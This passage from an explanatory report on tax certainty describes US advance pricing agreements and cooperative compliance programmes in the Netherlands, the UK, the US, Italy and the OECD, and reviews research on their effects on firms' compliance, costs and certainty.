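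Applicants should normally ask for at least five future years. If the Japanese group filed at the start of 2026 for the years 2026 to 2030 and waited the median time for a new bilateral agreement, it would sign around November 2029, with only two of the five years unfinished. The IRS typically wants at least three unfinished years, so it would probably ask the group to add 2031. Partly for this reason, agreements signed in 2025 covered six years on average, and a few covered fifteen. While it waits, the subsidiary files its returns as usual, and afterwards corrects them to match the agreement.

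The parties can also apply the method to earlier years, which the IRS calls a rollback. Of the agreements signed in 2025, 23% included one. A company may want a rollback to end an old dispute, but the IRS can insist on one and stop the process if the company refuses. A company that suspects it underpaid tax therefore takes some risk by applying for an agreement.

### Keeping to the agreement

Misey, who used to work in the IRS Chief Counsel's office, gives an example in *The IRS Updates The Advance Pricing Agreement Procedures* of a distributor that agrees to report a cost of between $9 and $10 for its goods. As long as it does so, Misey writes, the IRS will make no adjustment, impose no penalty and "not even audit the transfer pricing issue". The IRS promises slightly less in its own procedures. It will not reopen the choice of method, but it may check that the company followed the agreement,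 reported truthfully and made its calculations correctly.

Most checking starts from an annual report. In it, the company shows how it applied the method, corrects any false information it gave earlier, and signs a declaration under penalties of perjury. Under the model agreement, the company normally also needs an independent accountant's opinion that its financial statements are fair.

If the result falls outside the range, the company has to adjust its taxable income. Suppose the American subsidiary has an agreed range of 3% to 6% and earns $8 million on sales of $100 million. Depending on the agreement, it might reduce its taxable profit to $6 million, the top of the range, or to the median.

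Some agreements test the average result over the whole term instead of each year's result. A subsidiary that earned 8% one year and 2% the next would pass on its 5% average, even if both years fell outside the agreed range. Moses (2026), in *APA Results Should Make Sense Annually, IRS Official Says*, reports that the IRS now expects applicants' results to comply with the method every year.

The IRS can revoke an agreement for fraud or disregard of the rules, and the company then loses its protection from the first day of the first year it covered. It can cancel an agreement for lesser failings, such as a late annual report or a mistake about an important fact, generally from the start of the year concerned. If a critical assumption fails or the law changes materially, the IRS must cancel the agreement unless the parties agree on a revision. Since 1991 the agency has signed 2,676 APAs and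 cancelled or revoked only 11. This may be because companies behave well once they have an agreement, but it may also be because the IRS prefers to revise agreements or waive its right to cancel.

The IRS encourages companies to apply for renewal at least nine months before the agreement's last year ends. A company whose business and market have hardly changed can file a shorter request if the IRS permits it. The median bilateral renewal signed in 2025 still took almost 40 months. At that pace, a company that applied nine months ahead would be more than two and a half years into the new term before it had a signed agreement.

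### What an APA clears that a ruling does not

The paint company's letter ruling applied the law to one spin-off. An APA covers every sale of the agreed kind for several years, including sales to customers unknown when the parties signed. It can do this because it fixes a pricing method, while the price itself may change from year to year with costs and markets.

An APA can also settle questions of fact, which the IRS mostly avoids in its letter rulings. For example, the APA team has economists and several years to work out how much an independent distributor would earn, which is largely a question of fact. Once the agreement is in place, the company reports to the team every year, whereas a company with a letter ruling may never be audited.

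APAs are narrower than letter rulings in that they cover only dealings that are already under way or that the company has firmly committed to. A company cannot use one to find out how the IRS would treat a restructuring it is only considering. The public also learns less from APAs than from letter rulings, because the IRS must by law keep the agreements and their background documents confidential, and it publishes only annual statistics. A rival distributor therefore cannot find out what profit margin the IRS accepted.

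### Applications, agreements and waiting times

The IRS concluded 110 agreements in 2025 and received 178 applications.

| IRS, 2025 | Unilateral | Bilateral | Multilateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 23 | 153 | 2 | 178 |
| Agreements concluded | 14 | 90 | 6 | 110 |
| Pending at the end of the year | 61 | 543 | 18 | 622 |
| Median months, new agreements | 39.6 | 46.4 | – | 45.9* |
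| Median months, renewals | 34.8 | 39.8 | – | 38.4* |
| Median months, all | 37.2 | 41.8 | – | 41.6* |

*Unilateral and bilateral agreements only.

Involving a second government seems to add surprisingly little time. The median new bilateral agreement took about seven months longer than the median new unilateral one, though the comparison is rough because there were only 14 unilateral agreements, new or renewed. Most of the wait apparently comes from the work any APA requires, or from the queue.

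The IRS's backlog of applications for advance pricing agreements is growing. At its 2025 pace, the agency would need more than five and a half years to clear its pending cases, even if no one else applied. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026) reports that the IRS concluded 156 agreements in 2023 and 142 in 2024, and that the staff of the office handling them fell from 126 to 108 in 2025. Half of the agreements signed in 2025 were renewals, as are half of the pending cases, so many companies evidently think an agreement is worth another long wait.

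Other countries are not much faster. HMRC agreed 26 APAs in 2024–25, after an average of 43.9 months. It received 20 applications, down from 45 the year before. Japan had the world's largest caseload at the end of 2024, with 603 cases. Bloomberg Government's *How Countries Stack Up in OECD's 2024 APA Statistics Report* puts Japan's average at about 33 months and notes that Japan rejected no applicants.

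According to the OECD's *Advance pricing arrangement statistics*, countries with bilateral or multilateral programmes opened 1,168 cases in 2025, granted 943 and rejected 23. They had 4,334 cases open at the end of the year, and the average agreement took 40.2 months. Each country reports its own cases, so a bilateral agreement probably appears twice and the number of separate agreements is smaller. Authorities granted more agreements than in 2024, when EY (2025) counted 826 grants from almost the same number of applications.

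Companies do not always use the APA programmes available to them. Bloomberg Government's *OECD's Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step* (2025) reports that 80 jurisdictions allowed bilateral APAs in 2024, seven more than the year before. In the OECD figures for 2025, 23 of the jurisdictions that allow them, including Nigeria, Peru and Ukraine, had no cases.

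## How does cooperative compliance work in the Netherlands, the UK and elsewhere?

Letter rulings and advance pricing agreements each deal with a defined question. A large company also has many smaller doubts each year, about matters such as repairs, employee benefits and VAT, and a formal application for each would often cost more than the answer was worth. Cooperative compliance handles these doubts within a standing relationship, in which the firm discloses early and gets quick answers and lighter auditing in return. The firm must also keep internal controls that catch most of its mistakes.

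Both sides take a risk. The firm points out positions that an auditor might never have noticed, and the authority skips checks that might have found unpaid tax. The authority gains only if the firm discloses what matters, and countries differ mainly in how they try to ensure that it does.

### How the idea developed

In 2008 the OECD published a study of tax advisers' role in aggressive tax planning. The OECD concluded that authorities should also try to influence the companies that buy the advice, and proposed an "enhanced relationship" with those willing to disclose more than the law required. Authorities would learn how these companies worked, treat them impartially and respond promptly. *Tax supervision* (Stevens, Pheijffer and colleagues, 2012) quotes the OECD's warning that firms that stayed outside and were not open could not expect "to prosper at the expense of others". Authorities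 therefore still needed enough auditors to check the firms outside the relationship.

A second OECD report, in 2013, renamed the idea cooperative compliance, partly because the old name suggested that participants received favoured treatment. It also put more weight on internal controls. In 2016 a third report explained how to build and assess a tax control framework, the internal procedures by which a firm finds, decides and records its tax positions. They matter because even an honest firm can fail to disclose a doubtful position if its tax department doesn't know about it. Verouden's *Horizontal monitoring/ Cooperative compliance*, a presentation from the Dutch tax authority, sums up the requirements for a firm as being "willing" and "able".

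### The Dutch pilot and its critics

In April 2005, before the OECD had a name for cooperative compliance, the Dutch State Secretary for Finance announced a pilot with about twenty very large businesses. Officials called it horizontal monitoring, in contrast to "vertical" supervision through audits. Some businesses later complained that the old audits had often been fishing expeditions, in which inspectors did not say exactly what they were examining.

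The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, later offered agreements to other large businesses, then to medium-sized ones, and then to small ones through their advisers. Under the model agreement for larger businesses, the company promised to maintain internal controls and to submit, as soon as possible, any position the authority might disagree with. The authority promised to give its view quickly and to settle returns soon after the company filed them. The agreement did not change either side's rights or duties under tax law, and officials could depart from its standard text only in very exceptional circumstances.

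By the end of 2011, 33,462 of the about 600,000 small businesses in the target group had joined through their advisers. By then the government had appointed an external committee, chaired by the tax professor Leo Stevens, to evaluate the scheme. The committee was not wholly independent, because one of its five members also worked at the tax authority. It interviewed other supervisory bodies, held round-table discussions with taxpayers, advisers, academics and officials, and surveyed the authority's staff.

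Stevens and colleagues thought horizontal monitoring was the right approach, particularly for very large businesses. But they found that the authority had developed it largely by intuition and lacked the information to manage it properly or measure its effects. They considered trust alone "too weak a basis" and said the authority needed grounds for it. The authority had also underestimated how complicated the scheme would become once it included small businesses.

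Participants in the round-table discussions had more specific complaints. The authority had not specified the minimum a tax control framework had to contain. Some local offices had embraced the new approach, while inspectors elsewhere kept looking for errors as before. Advisers felt pressure to sign up their clients, and taxpayers did not know whether they would be penalised for errors they reported themselves. Nobody had measured compliance before the scheme began, so it was hard to show that compliance had improved. Later studies have tried to supply the missing evidence.

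Advisers also reported that officials regularly discouraged them from taking positions near the limits of the law, saying they did not expect this from an office in horizontal monitoring. This is only the advisers' account, but if it is accurate, some firms may have felt pressure to give up readings of the law that a court would have accepted, even though the agreement left their legal rights intact.

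### The present Dutch rules

The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, changed its cooperative compliance system in 2020 and now treats companies differently according to their size. Its guide to supervising large organisations, *Leidraad Toezicht Grote Ondernemingen* (2023), sets out the rules.

| Group | Which businesses | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | The 100 largest and most complex companies | Individual supervision plan; no agreement available |
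| Large | At least two of: assets above €20 million, more than 250 employees, turnover above €40 million | Optional three-year agreement, if the company meets six entry criteria |
| Medium-sized and small | Businesses below those limits | Optional participation through a tax adviser that has an agreement |

Every company in the top 100 gets an individual supervision plan, whether or not it wants one. According to Verouden, the authority scores each of these companies on its openness and the maturity of its control framework. Officials also collect documents such as the company's tax strategy, auditor's report and country-by-country report, which shows where a multinational earns its profits and pays tax. The plan divides the work between the company and the officials. They discuss progress every year, and a board representative joins a fuller evaluation every three years.

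A company in the large group must request an agreement. It must be willing to disclose its tax affairs and to maintain a working relationship based on trust, understanding and openness. It also needs a written tax strategy, an analysis of its tax risks, and a working system for monitoring the most important ones. The sixth criterion is that the company must ensure the reliability of information that the authority uses to tax other people, such as wage data about employees.

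The company's top managers first meet officials, who ask about their attitude to tax. The authority is reluctant to proceed with a company that constantly tries to stretch the limits of the law, because such a company would need permanent close supervision. The company then assesses itself against the six criteria and sends the results to the authority. If it falls short, it draws up an improvement plan with deadlines. Both sides also try to resolve old audits and disputes before they sign, so they can concentrate on current questions.

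The agreement is a short standard document about how the two sides will behave, with no deals on particular tax positions. The authority promises to handle questions, returns and refunds quickly, to adjust its supervision to the quality of the company's controls, and to explain why it asks for information. It also shares its plan for supervising the company. The authority can suspend the agreement, for example if it suspects fraud, and then stops sharing the plan. It can end the agreement early only for serious reasons and after talking to the company.

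The authority cannot maintain this kind of relationship with every smaller business, so it relies on their advisers. It examines the adviser's quality system, or relies on the standards of the adviser's professional body. The adviser then registers suitable clients. For medium-sized clients, officials make a limited check within two weeks, or four if they need a meeting, and normally accept the registration. They generally do not select the client's income and corporation tax returns for further examination, but they can still do so in a random sample or if they have concrete signs of a material error.

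The Belastingdienst's *Jaarrapportage 2024* reports an increase in registrations of small and medium-sized businesses in this part of the system. The Belastingdienst has also announced a pilot that uses what it already knows about the quality of these advisers' work to check less after filing. But a business can still join only if its adviser has an agreement.

### One doubtful position, from discovery to answer

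Suppose a Dutch bakery group with a three-year agreement spends €5 million overhauling its ovens. If the work counts as maintenance, the group can deduct the whole cost this year and save €1.29 million at the main corporate tax rate of 25.8%. If it counts as an improvement, the group has to spread the cost over, say, ten years, and saves €129,000 this year. The overhaul replaced worn parts but also made the ovens more efficient, so either treatment is arguable.

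First, someone has to notice the problem. The accounts department might well book the invoices as repairs, as it always has. But under the group's rules, every repair bill above €250,000 goes to the tax manager, who thinks officials might object to deducting the whole cost at once. That is enough reason to raise it with them. Participants in the Stevens Committee's discussions said a company should raise an issue if it expects the authority may read the rules differently, even if the company is confident in its own reading.

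The tax manager writes to the group's client coordinator, its main contact at the tax authority, to ask for a prior consultation (*vooroverleg*). The letter must describe the facts fully and ask a clear question. A company without an agreement can also ask for a consultation, but the group should get its answer sooner, because officials can rely on its account of the facts and concentrate on the legal question. If they need to know more about what the work changed, a specialist can visit the bakery. The IRS's lawyers, by contrast, would probably decline to issue a letter ruling on a question that depended so heavily on the facts.

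The authority replies in writing, and can state its position, offer a settlement agreement on the point, or decline the request. It declines requests that test the limits of tax law or concern transactions with no real substance. It also applies additional rules to cross-border questions, and tightened those rules in a reform of Dutch rulings.

Suppose the officials conclude that €3 million of the work was maintenance and €2 million was improvement. If the group accepts this, it deducts €3.2 million this year, which is all of the maintenance cost and a tenth of the improvement cost. Its tax return then contains no surprise on this point, and the authority can settle the return quickly.

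If the group disagrees, it can still file a return that deducts all €5 million, and go to court if the authority refuses the deduction. Participants in the committee's discussions called this agreeing to disagree, and said the two sides can have an agreement even if they differ over the law. When a company signs with old disputes still open, the Belastingdienst first tries to agree on the facts with the company, so that the court has to decide only the legal question. It would make sense to agree on the facts about the ovens first too.

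Disclosure may have cost the bakery group money, because it would have kept the full deduction if it had said nothing and no auditor had looked. In return, the group gets an early answer instead of risking a back-tax bill with interest several years later.

### What is in a tax control framework?

The bakery's rule about repair bills is one small part of its tax control framework. Dutch companies can design their own frameworks, but the Belastingdienst describes the elements it expects to discuss with them.

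The board first decides on a tax strategy, including how much tax risk it will accept. The company then makes particular people responsible for tax and makes sure they hear about important events in time. For example, if the sales department starts storing goods in Germany without telling anyone in tax, the company may not realise that it has to register for VAT there.

Next, the company lists what could go wrong in its tax returns, and estimates how likely each error is and how much it would matter. A risk that could cause a material error by itself is a "key risk". The company decides whether to accept, avoid, insure against or reduce each risk. Common ways to reduce a risk include requiring a second person's approval, separating the jobs of ordering and paying, and reconciling tax returns with the accounts. The company also has to know that its computer systems record every transaction.

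Finally, the company monitors whether these controls work, often by checking a statistical sample. Suppose the bakery group buys €300 million of goods and services a year and regards €3 million of wrongly recorded purchases as a material error. It picks 300 euros at random from the €300 million and checks the invoice behind each one, so large invoices are more likely to be checked. If €3 million, or 1% of the total, were wrongly recorded, the chance of finding no error would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 are correct, the group can be about 95% confident that the errors total less than €3 million.

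The sample only helps if the person checking an invoice can recognise an error. If the group's staff believe that all oven work is maintenance, they will mark the overhaul as correct every time. The sample also can't include transactions that never reached the accounts. Companies therefore also need to look for risks missing from their list, and the Dutch guide recommends that they collect separate evidence on this.

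### How does an authority test the framework?

Dutch officials want to know whether a framework is well designed, whether the company has put it in place, and whether it works in practice. For the bakery's rule on repair bills, a written procedure would show the design. A setting in the accounting software that sends large bills to the tax manager would show that the rule is in place. To find out whether it works, officials could ask for last year's repair bills above €250,000 and count how many reached the tax manager.

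Before signing an agreement, tax officials broadly review the company's self-assessment and the evidence behind it, but they do not repeat all the company's tests. The company must then check at least once a year that its returns contain no material errors connected with its key risks, and it periodically discusses the results with the tax authority. At least once during the three years, officials also compare their own list of risks with the company's. A risk that appears only on the officials' list suggests that the company's analysis missed something.

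The authority also uses work that others have done. It calls this the onion-skin model, because the company's own controls form the inner layers and the checks by its advisers and external auditor the outer ones. The more officials know about the quality of each layer, the less they need to do themselves. But an external auditor checks whether the accounts are fair overall, and may overlook a tax error that is too small to matter to shareholders.

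The current rules require more of companies than the original scheme did. Meijburg & Co's *Horizontal Monitoring Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* describes a shift from cooperation to monitoring, in which the authority holds back from auditing but expects companies to audit themselves and share the results. This addresses the Stevens Committee's objection that trust needs a basis, but it also moves part of the cost of supervision to companies, which some participants in the committee's discussions had already complained about.

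The Dutch authority asks about the board's strategy and appetite for risk as well as a company's controls, because good controls do not show that its intentions are good. A company that wanted to push tax avoidance as far as possible would also benefit from accurate records, a capable tax department and a complete list of doubtful positions.

### How HMRC rates large British businesses

In the UK, HMRC assigns each large business a customer compliance manager, who is expected to know the business well and keep in regular contact with it. The business does not sign an agreement. HMRC's large business directorate deals with around 2,000 groups, according to ICAEW's *HMRC large business directorate sets benchmark for taxpayer engagement*. A group belongs there if it has a UK turnover of at least £200 million, has particularly complex tax affairs or works in a complex sector.

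The customer compliance manager also carries out the Business Risk Review. HMRC considers how much risk the business presents because of its size, complexity and rate of change, and how far the business reduces that risk through its behaviour, including its openness with HMRC. A bank that has just bought a foreign competitor will have complicated tax affairs however honest it is, but it can improve its position by telling HMRC early about the difficult points.

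The review gives a business one of four risk ratings, which HMRC's *Tax Compliance Risk Management* lists as low, moderate, moderate-high and high. HMRC uses the ratings to decide where to send its staff. The older version of the review had only two ratings, "low risk" and "non-low risk", as Taxation (2017) reported when HMRC was consulting on a replacement. Businesses that narrowly missed the low-risk rating were therefore rated the same as the riskiest ones, and had little to gain from a modest improvement.

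To get a low rating, a business must meet a list of indicators, some of which resemble the Dutch entry criteria. *HMRC guidelines for compliance*, by the accountancy firm RSM UK, mentions documented processes, regular checks on controls, and a table of tax risks. HMRC revises the list when the law changes. Its *Updates* records that in June 2025 it added the new top-up tax, part of an international agreement to tax large multinationals' profits at 15% or more.

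The main difference from the Dutch agreements is that a British business cannot opt out. A Dutch company in the large group need not ask for an agreement, and without one it still has a client coordinator and can request prior consultations. In its Framework for Co-operative Compliance, HMRC explains what it expects of all large businesses, and it treats failure to follow the framework as a sign of higher risk. A British company that does not disclose its doubtful positions may therefore be audited more. The Dutch top 100 are in a similar position, because the tax authority scores them whether or not they want to cooperate.

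HMRC's approach reaches businesses that would never volunteer, which are often the ones an authority most needs to know about. But it gives a business less to rely on than the Dutch approach, because a British rating is mainly a tool for HMRC's own planning, while a Dutch agreement lasts three years and lists what the company can expect from the authority. RSM UK complains that HMRC applies the system inconsistently, that reviews largely stopped during the main pandemic years, and that many large businesses have no customer compliance manager. The last complaint may refer to companies just below the £200 million threshold.

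The UK National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026) reports that 33% of the compliance interventions HMRC opened into large businesses in 2024–25 began when the business itself disclosed an issue. This suggests that HMRC learns about problems through its relationship with businesses, but also that disclosure can lead to an investigation rather than a quick answer. The interventions HMRC closed that year had lasted 17 months on average, down from 35 months in 2021–22. The average covers all cases, so those that began with a disclosure may have been quicker.

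Cooperation has not ended investigations either. HMRC's *Customer compliance*, which covers 2022–23, says the tax authority was actively investigating about half of the UK's largest businesses at any one time. In October 2025 its open interventions into large businesses covered £70.1 billion of tax under consideration, according to the National Audit Office. That figure is an early estimate of how much tax might be due, and HMRC often finds that the actual amount is much lower.

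Most businesses seem content with the arrangement. HMRC's *The Large Business Survey 2025* covered 558 heads of tax and finance directors, about 30% of the large business population, and most reported a positive overall experience. But an arrangement that satisfies companies does not necessarily serve the public, and critics accused HMRC of being too accommodating in its settlement with the bank Goldman Sachs.

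### The United States: agreeing on a return before filing

The IRS launched its Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) in 2005, the same year as the Dutch pilot. A large corporation in the programme discloses its transactions during the year, and the IRS tries to settle any doubtful points before the company files its return, so much of the audit happens early. If the bakery group were American and in the programme, its tax manager would discuss the ovens with an IRS team that was already examining the rest of that year's tax.

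The IRS admits taxpayers to CAP for one tax year at a time. It opened applications for 2027 in September, with a deadline of 30 October, and will tell applicants in February 2027 whether it has accepted them (IRS, 2026). Applicants for 2026 needed at least $10 million in assets and had to meet other conditions (IRS, 2025). *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period* announces no substantive changes to eligibility for 2027.

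A company returning to the IRS's Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) can generally have no more than one filed return and one unfiled return still open when its new CAP year begins. The IRS makes exceptions, including for companies waiting for an advance pricing agreement. Without the limit, officials could have to examine several old years while keeping up with the current one. For a similar reason, the Dutch authority prefers to clear up old disputes before it signs an agreement, but it can sign while some remain open.

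The US Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) gives a company more certainty about a particular year than a Dutch agreement does, because the IRS works through that year's issues with the company. This takes a lot of officials' time. The Dutch authority saves time by leaving much of the checking to the company, and accepts that it will know less about each return.

### Italy: certified controls and lower thresholds

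Italy set up its regime, *adempimento collaborativo*, in 2015 and strengthened it in 2023. As in the Netherlands, companies need a system for controlling tax risks and can discuss uncertain questions with the authority in advance. But according to the Italian revenue agency, the Agenzia delle Entrate (2026), an Italian company must also have an independent professional certify the system before applying to join.

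Certification saves officials work and gives companies a clearer standard to meet, which some Dutch participants had asked for in 2012. But the company chooses and pays the certifier, who may be reluctant to disappoint a client. Officials therefore still need to check some of the systems themselves.

Italy has also addressed whether reporting a problem can lead to a penalty, which worried Dutch taxpayers. Under the 2023 reform, a company in the regime that discloses a tax risk fully and in time still owes the tax if the agency later rejects its position, but it generally pays no administrative penalty unless it acted fraudulently.

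The regime was at first open only to the very largest companies, and the government is gradually extending it to others. Confindustria's *Adempimento collaborativo* (2025), from the Italian employers' federation, gives the minimum turnover as €500 million from 2026 and €100 million from 2028. The federation expected about 1,500 companies in Lombardy alone to qualify in 2026 and more than 4,300 from 2028.

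Far fewer have joined so far. Italy's tax agency admitted 79 companies in 2025, up from 31 the year before, bringing the total to 221 (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026). If even a quarter of the Lombard companies that qualify from 2028 applied, the agency would have to deal with more than 1,000 additional companies from that region alone. It would then need to recruit many more specialists or give each company less attention.

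*Decreto legislativo 7 agosto 2026, n. 148* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026) amended the regime again in August 2026. The revenue agency has also published guidance answering questions from participating companies, trade associations and professional bodies. The answers cover certification, the code of conduct, the rewards for taking part and the ways a company can leave (Diritto Bancario, 2026). Because they are published, other companies can use them too, which is not possible when a company talks privately with a Dutch client coordinator.

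### ICAP: several countries at once

A multinational that has good relations with one country's tax authority may still face an audit in another country. The OECD's International Compliance Assurance Programme (ICAP) lets a multinational submit its documents to several tax authorities at once. The authorities use its country-by-country report and other information to assess its transfer pricing and certain other international risks, and each then tells the company whether it considers those risks low.

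In the transfer pricing example, a group has a factory in one country and a distributor in another. If the factory charged the distributor €80 a unit, both tax authorities might conclude that the price carried little risk and needed no further examination for the next few years. At €60, the factory's tax authority would probably refuse to give that assurance. The group would then know about the problem before an audit began, and could change the price or apply for an advance pricing agreement.

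ICAP should take less time than an advance pricing agreement because the authorities do not have to negotiate an exact method. It also gives weaker assurance, because an authority that rates a risk as low indicates how it expects to use its auditors but does not promise that the price is correct. ICAP therefore suits a group that has fairly ordinary arrangements and mainly wants to avoid several separate audits. A group with a seriously disputed price would do better with a bilateral agreement.

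Bulgaria became the 24th country participating in the International Compliance Assurance Programme (ICAP) in March 2026, according to RegFollower (2026). The programme remains small. When it had 22 participating jurisdictions, EY counted 20 cases completed since it began. By comparison, tax authorities grant hundreds of advance pricing agreements every year.

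## Does cooperative compliance make firms more compliant?

Researchers have not yet shown convincingly that joining a cooperative compliance programme makes a firm pay more of the tax it owes. There is better evidence that participants become more certain of their tax position, and some evidence that their costs rise less than other firms'. In its early years the American programme used far more staff time than ordinary audits, although tax authorities had hoped to save time.

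### Why the effect is hard to measure

Firms that join often comply already, because authorities look for compliant firms. The IRS chose the first 17 companies in the American Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) partly for their lack of aggressive tax positions, according to *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS. Austria began a pilot of horizontal monitoring in 2011, inspired by the Dutch scheme, and admitted only large firms that could show they had complied in the past. If firms like these later make few errors, the programme may not be the reason.

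The Austrian pilot shows signs of this selection. *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms’ Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management* (Eberhartinger and Zieser, 2021) surveyed nine of the 13 participating firms and 31 other large firms. On average, participants rated the quality of their tax risk management at 5.5 out of 7, while the other firms rated theirs at 4.3. But both groups reported almost the same improvement over the preceding years, so the participants probably had better systems when they joined.

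Selection is less apparent in the Netherlands. In *Cooperative compliance programmes* (2021), Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues used surveys from 2014 to 2018 to compare large Dutch organisations inside and outside the scheme. They found few differences in organisational characteristics, except that larger organisations were more likely to take part. Participants could still differ from other firms in their attitude to tax, which is harder to observe than size.

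Auditing participants less also distorts the comparison. Suppose there are 100 participants and 100 other firms, and 20 in each group make a serious error. If officials audit ten participants and 50 of the others, they will find about two errors among the participants and ten among the others, so participants will appear to make a fifth as many errors.

A third difficulty is that audit statistics can make a programme look worse than it is. If the Dutch bakery group gives up a doubtful deduction after talking to officials, it pays more tax, but its return is correct from the start, so no auditor records the increase.

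### Do participants pay more of the tax they owe?

*The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem of lighter auditing by using audits that the Dutch tax authority carried out specially for the research. The authority selected the firms largely at random rather than by apparent risk. The final sample was 169 large businesses, 47 of them in horizontal monitoring. The firms' tax managers or other senior staff first answered a survey about their controls and their relationship with the authority. Between 2014 and 2016, auditors then examined each firm's VAT return for 2013 and its latest corporate tax return.

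The auditors corrected 57% of the VAT returns and 59% of the corporate tax returns. The corrections averaged about €70,000 of VAT and €1.8 million of taxable profit. Participants in horizontal monitoring did not have significantly fewer or smaller corrections than other firms. With only 47 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers did find that, with other factors held constant, firms that reported a better working relationship with the authority had fewer and smaller corporate tax corrections. They found no such effect for VAT, perhaps because junior staff and automated systems handle most VAT, while the managers who meet officials decide corporate tax questions.

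This result is fragile. On its own, the quality of the relationship was almost uncorrelated with the size of the corrections. The effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for how fairly firms thought the authority treated them. Firms that felt fairly treated tended to have better relationships, but among firms with equally good relationships, those that felt more fairly treated had larger corrections. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this. They also used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the result for the size of corrections would not reach the 5% significance level.

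Siglé and colleagues suggest that participation had no separate effect because participants already scored higher on the relationship, openness and controls, and these factors accounted for its benefits. But participation did not correlate significantly with corrections even before they added those factors. Three of the four researchers also worked for the tax authority, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The team reported this unhelpful result plainly.

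Firms with better internal controls had fewer corrections to both taxes, but the total amount corrected was not smaller. Controls may therefore catch careless mistakes without stopping deliberate non-compliance. The researchers also considered that good controls might help firms hide deliberate non-compliance. *Tax control and corporate VAT compliance*, a later study by a team that again included Siglé and Goslinga, gives some reason to doubt this. Among firms with aggressive tax strategies, those with better controls had less intentional non-compliance, though the quality of controls made no difference for more conservative firms.

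Dutch surveys had more favourable results. The Dutch tax authority's own evaluation, which Eberhartinger and Zieser summarise, found a positive association between horizontal monitoring and compliance. In *Corporate tax compliance* (2018), a survey of 271 large Dutch organisations, those that trusted the authority more were also more compliant. Neither result shows that a programme caused the difference. In Austria, participants did not report a significantly larger improvement in compliance than other firms. They paid an average of 23% of their profits in tax over the long term, and this share did not visibly rise or fall during the pilot.

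Even a good audit is an imperfect measure of compliance. A correction shows that an auditor disagreed with the firm, but the firm may have been right, as the PepsiCo case showed. Burton (2007) made a related objection to the Australian approach, which treats firms differently according to whether they comply. He doubted that officials can tell which firms are complying where the law has no clear answer.

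### Are participants more certain of their position?

The Austrian participants thought cooperative compliance made firms more compliant. On a scale from −3 (strong decrease) to +3 (strong increase), they rated the change in their tax certainty at +2.2 on average, while other firms rated theirs at −0.4. The difference is large, though the sample was small. The advice they received during the pilot did not legally bind the authority, but both sides seem to have followed it. Firms that wanted stronger protection could still apply for a binding ruling.

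American data support the same conclusion without relying on firms' opinions. TIGTA compared 273 CAP returns with 17,214 ordinary audits of companies with more than $250 million in assets, all closed in fiscal years 2007 to 2011. The IRS finished with a CAP return about eight and a half months after the company filed it, compared with about 40 months for an ordinary audit. In an Arizona State University dissertation, Paparcuri (2020) used the number of tax years that companies reported as still open to measure the length of their conflicts with the IRS, and found that CAP participants had shorter ones.

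Another measure is the reserves that American companies record in their accounts for tax positions the authorities might reject. *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits* (Beck and Lisowsky, 2014) used these reserves to show that companies with a moderate amount of uncertainty were the most likely to join CAP. Those with very little may not have needed the programme, and those with a great deal may have had too much to disclose. Participants' reserves fell after they joined, so less remained unsettled, perhaps because the IRS had accepted their positions or because they had given up the doubtful ones.

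### What does it cost the firm?

Participating firms in Austria reported an average change in compliance costs of +0.2, against +1.3 for other firms on the same scale, so participants' costs rose less but did not fall. The comparison is rough because participants described the four to seven years since they joined, while most other firms described the past ten years. Eberhartinger and Zieser adjusted for this, but the figures are still firms' impressions rather than amounts of money.

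The government's evaluation, *Horizontal Monitoring Evaluationsbericht* (2016), was more optimistic. According to a presentation by the tax scholar Ehrke-Rabel, it concluded that the scheme was likely to reduce firms' costs. Zieser was also on the evaluation team, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

### What does it cost the authority?

In the American pilot, a CAP return took 2,911 hours of IRS staff time on average, compared with 855 for an ordinary audit. The time spent on the 273 CAP returns would have covered about 930 ordinary audits. TIGTA found similar patterns when it compared companies by size and industry, so the larger size of CAP companies probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

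IRS staff recommended slightly more additional tax per return in CAP than in ordinary audits, but much less per hour of work ($2,939 against $8,448). This comparison is unfair to CAP because 77% of staff hours went to work before filing, and nobody measured how much tax that work led companies to pay. CAP also became more efficient, with hours per return falling from 4,348 in 2007 to 2,450 in 2011, but the 2011 figure was still more than three times that for an ordinary audit.

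The IRS hoped CAP would free staff to audit other companies. In *Corporate Tax Compliance* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reported that the IRS had not evaluated whether the programme was meeting its goals or whether to expand it. Austria's evaluators expected staff to move to riskier taxpayers only in the medium term. In *Horizontal monitoring in Austria* (2018), Enachescu, Zieser and colleagues found that officials outside the pilot were sceptical at the start and remained so.

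### When do both sides gain?

A programme can benefit both a firm and a tax authority even though they want opposite things. In *When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?*, De Simone, Sansing and Seidman modelled mathematically how each side behaves inside and outside a programme. In their model, firms in a programme are less likely to claim positions with weak legal support, and the authority is less likely to challenge strong ones, so both sides spend less on audits and disputes.

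An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose a firm has two doubtful deductions, each worth €1 million in tax. In court, the firm would have an 80% chance of winning on the strong one and a 20% chance on the weak one. A dispute costs each side €250,000.

Outside a programme, an auditor who finds one of the deductions cannot tell which kind it is. The authority would win half of such disputes, making each challenge worth €500,000 on average, so it challenges every deduction it finds. The firm claims both and hopes the auditor misses them.

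Inside the programme, the firm discloses the two deductions and the facts behind them. If it claimed the weak one, the authority would challenge it, and the firm would spend €250,000 for a 20% chance of saving €1 million, so it gives up that deduction. The authority does not challenge the strong one for the same reason, and there is no dispute.

| Chance that an auditor finds each deduction | Firm outside | Firm inside | Authority outside | Authority inside |
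|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €1.55 million | €1 million | €0.15 million | €1 million |
| 90% | €0.65 million | €1 million | €0.45 million | €1 million |

*Average tax saved by the firm, and average tax collected by the authority on the two deductions, after dispute costs.*

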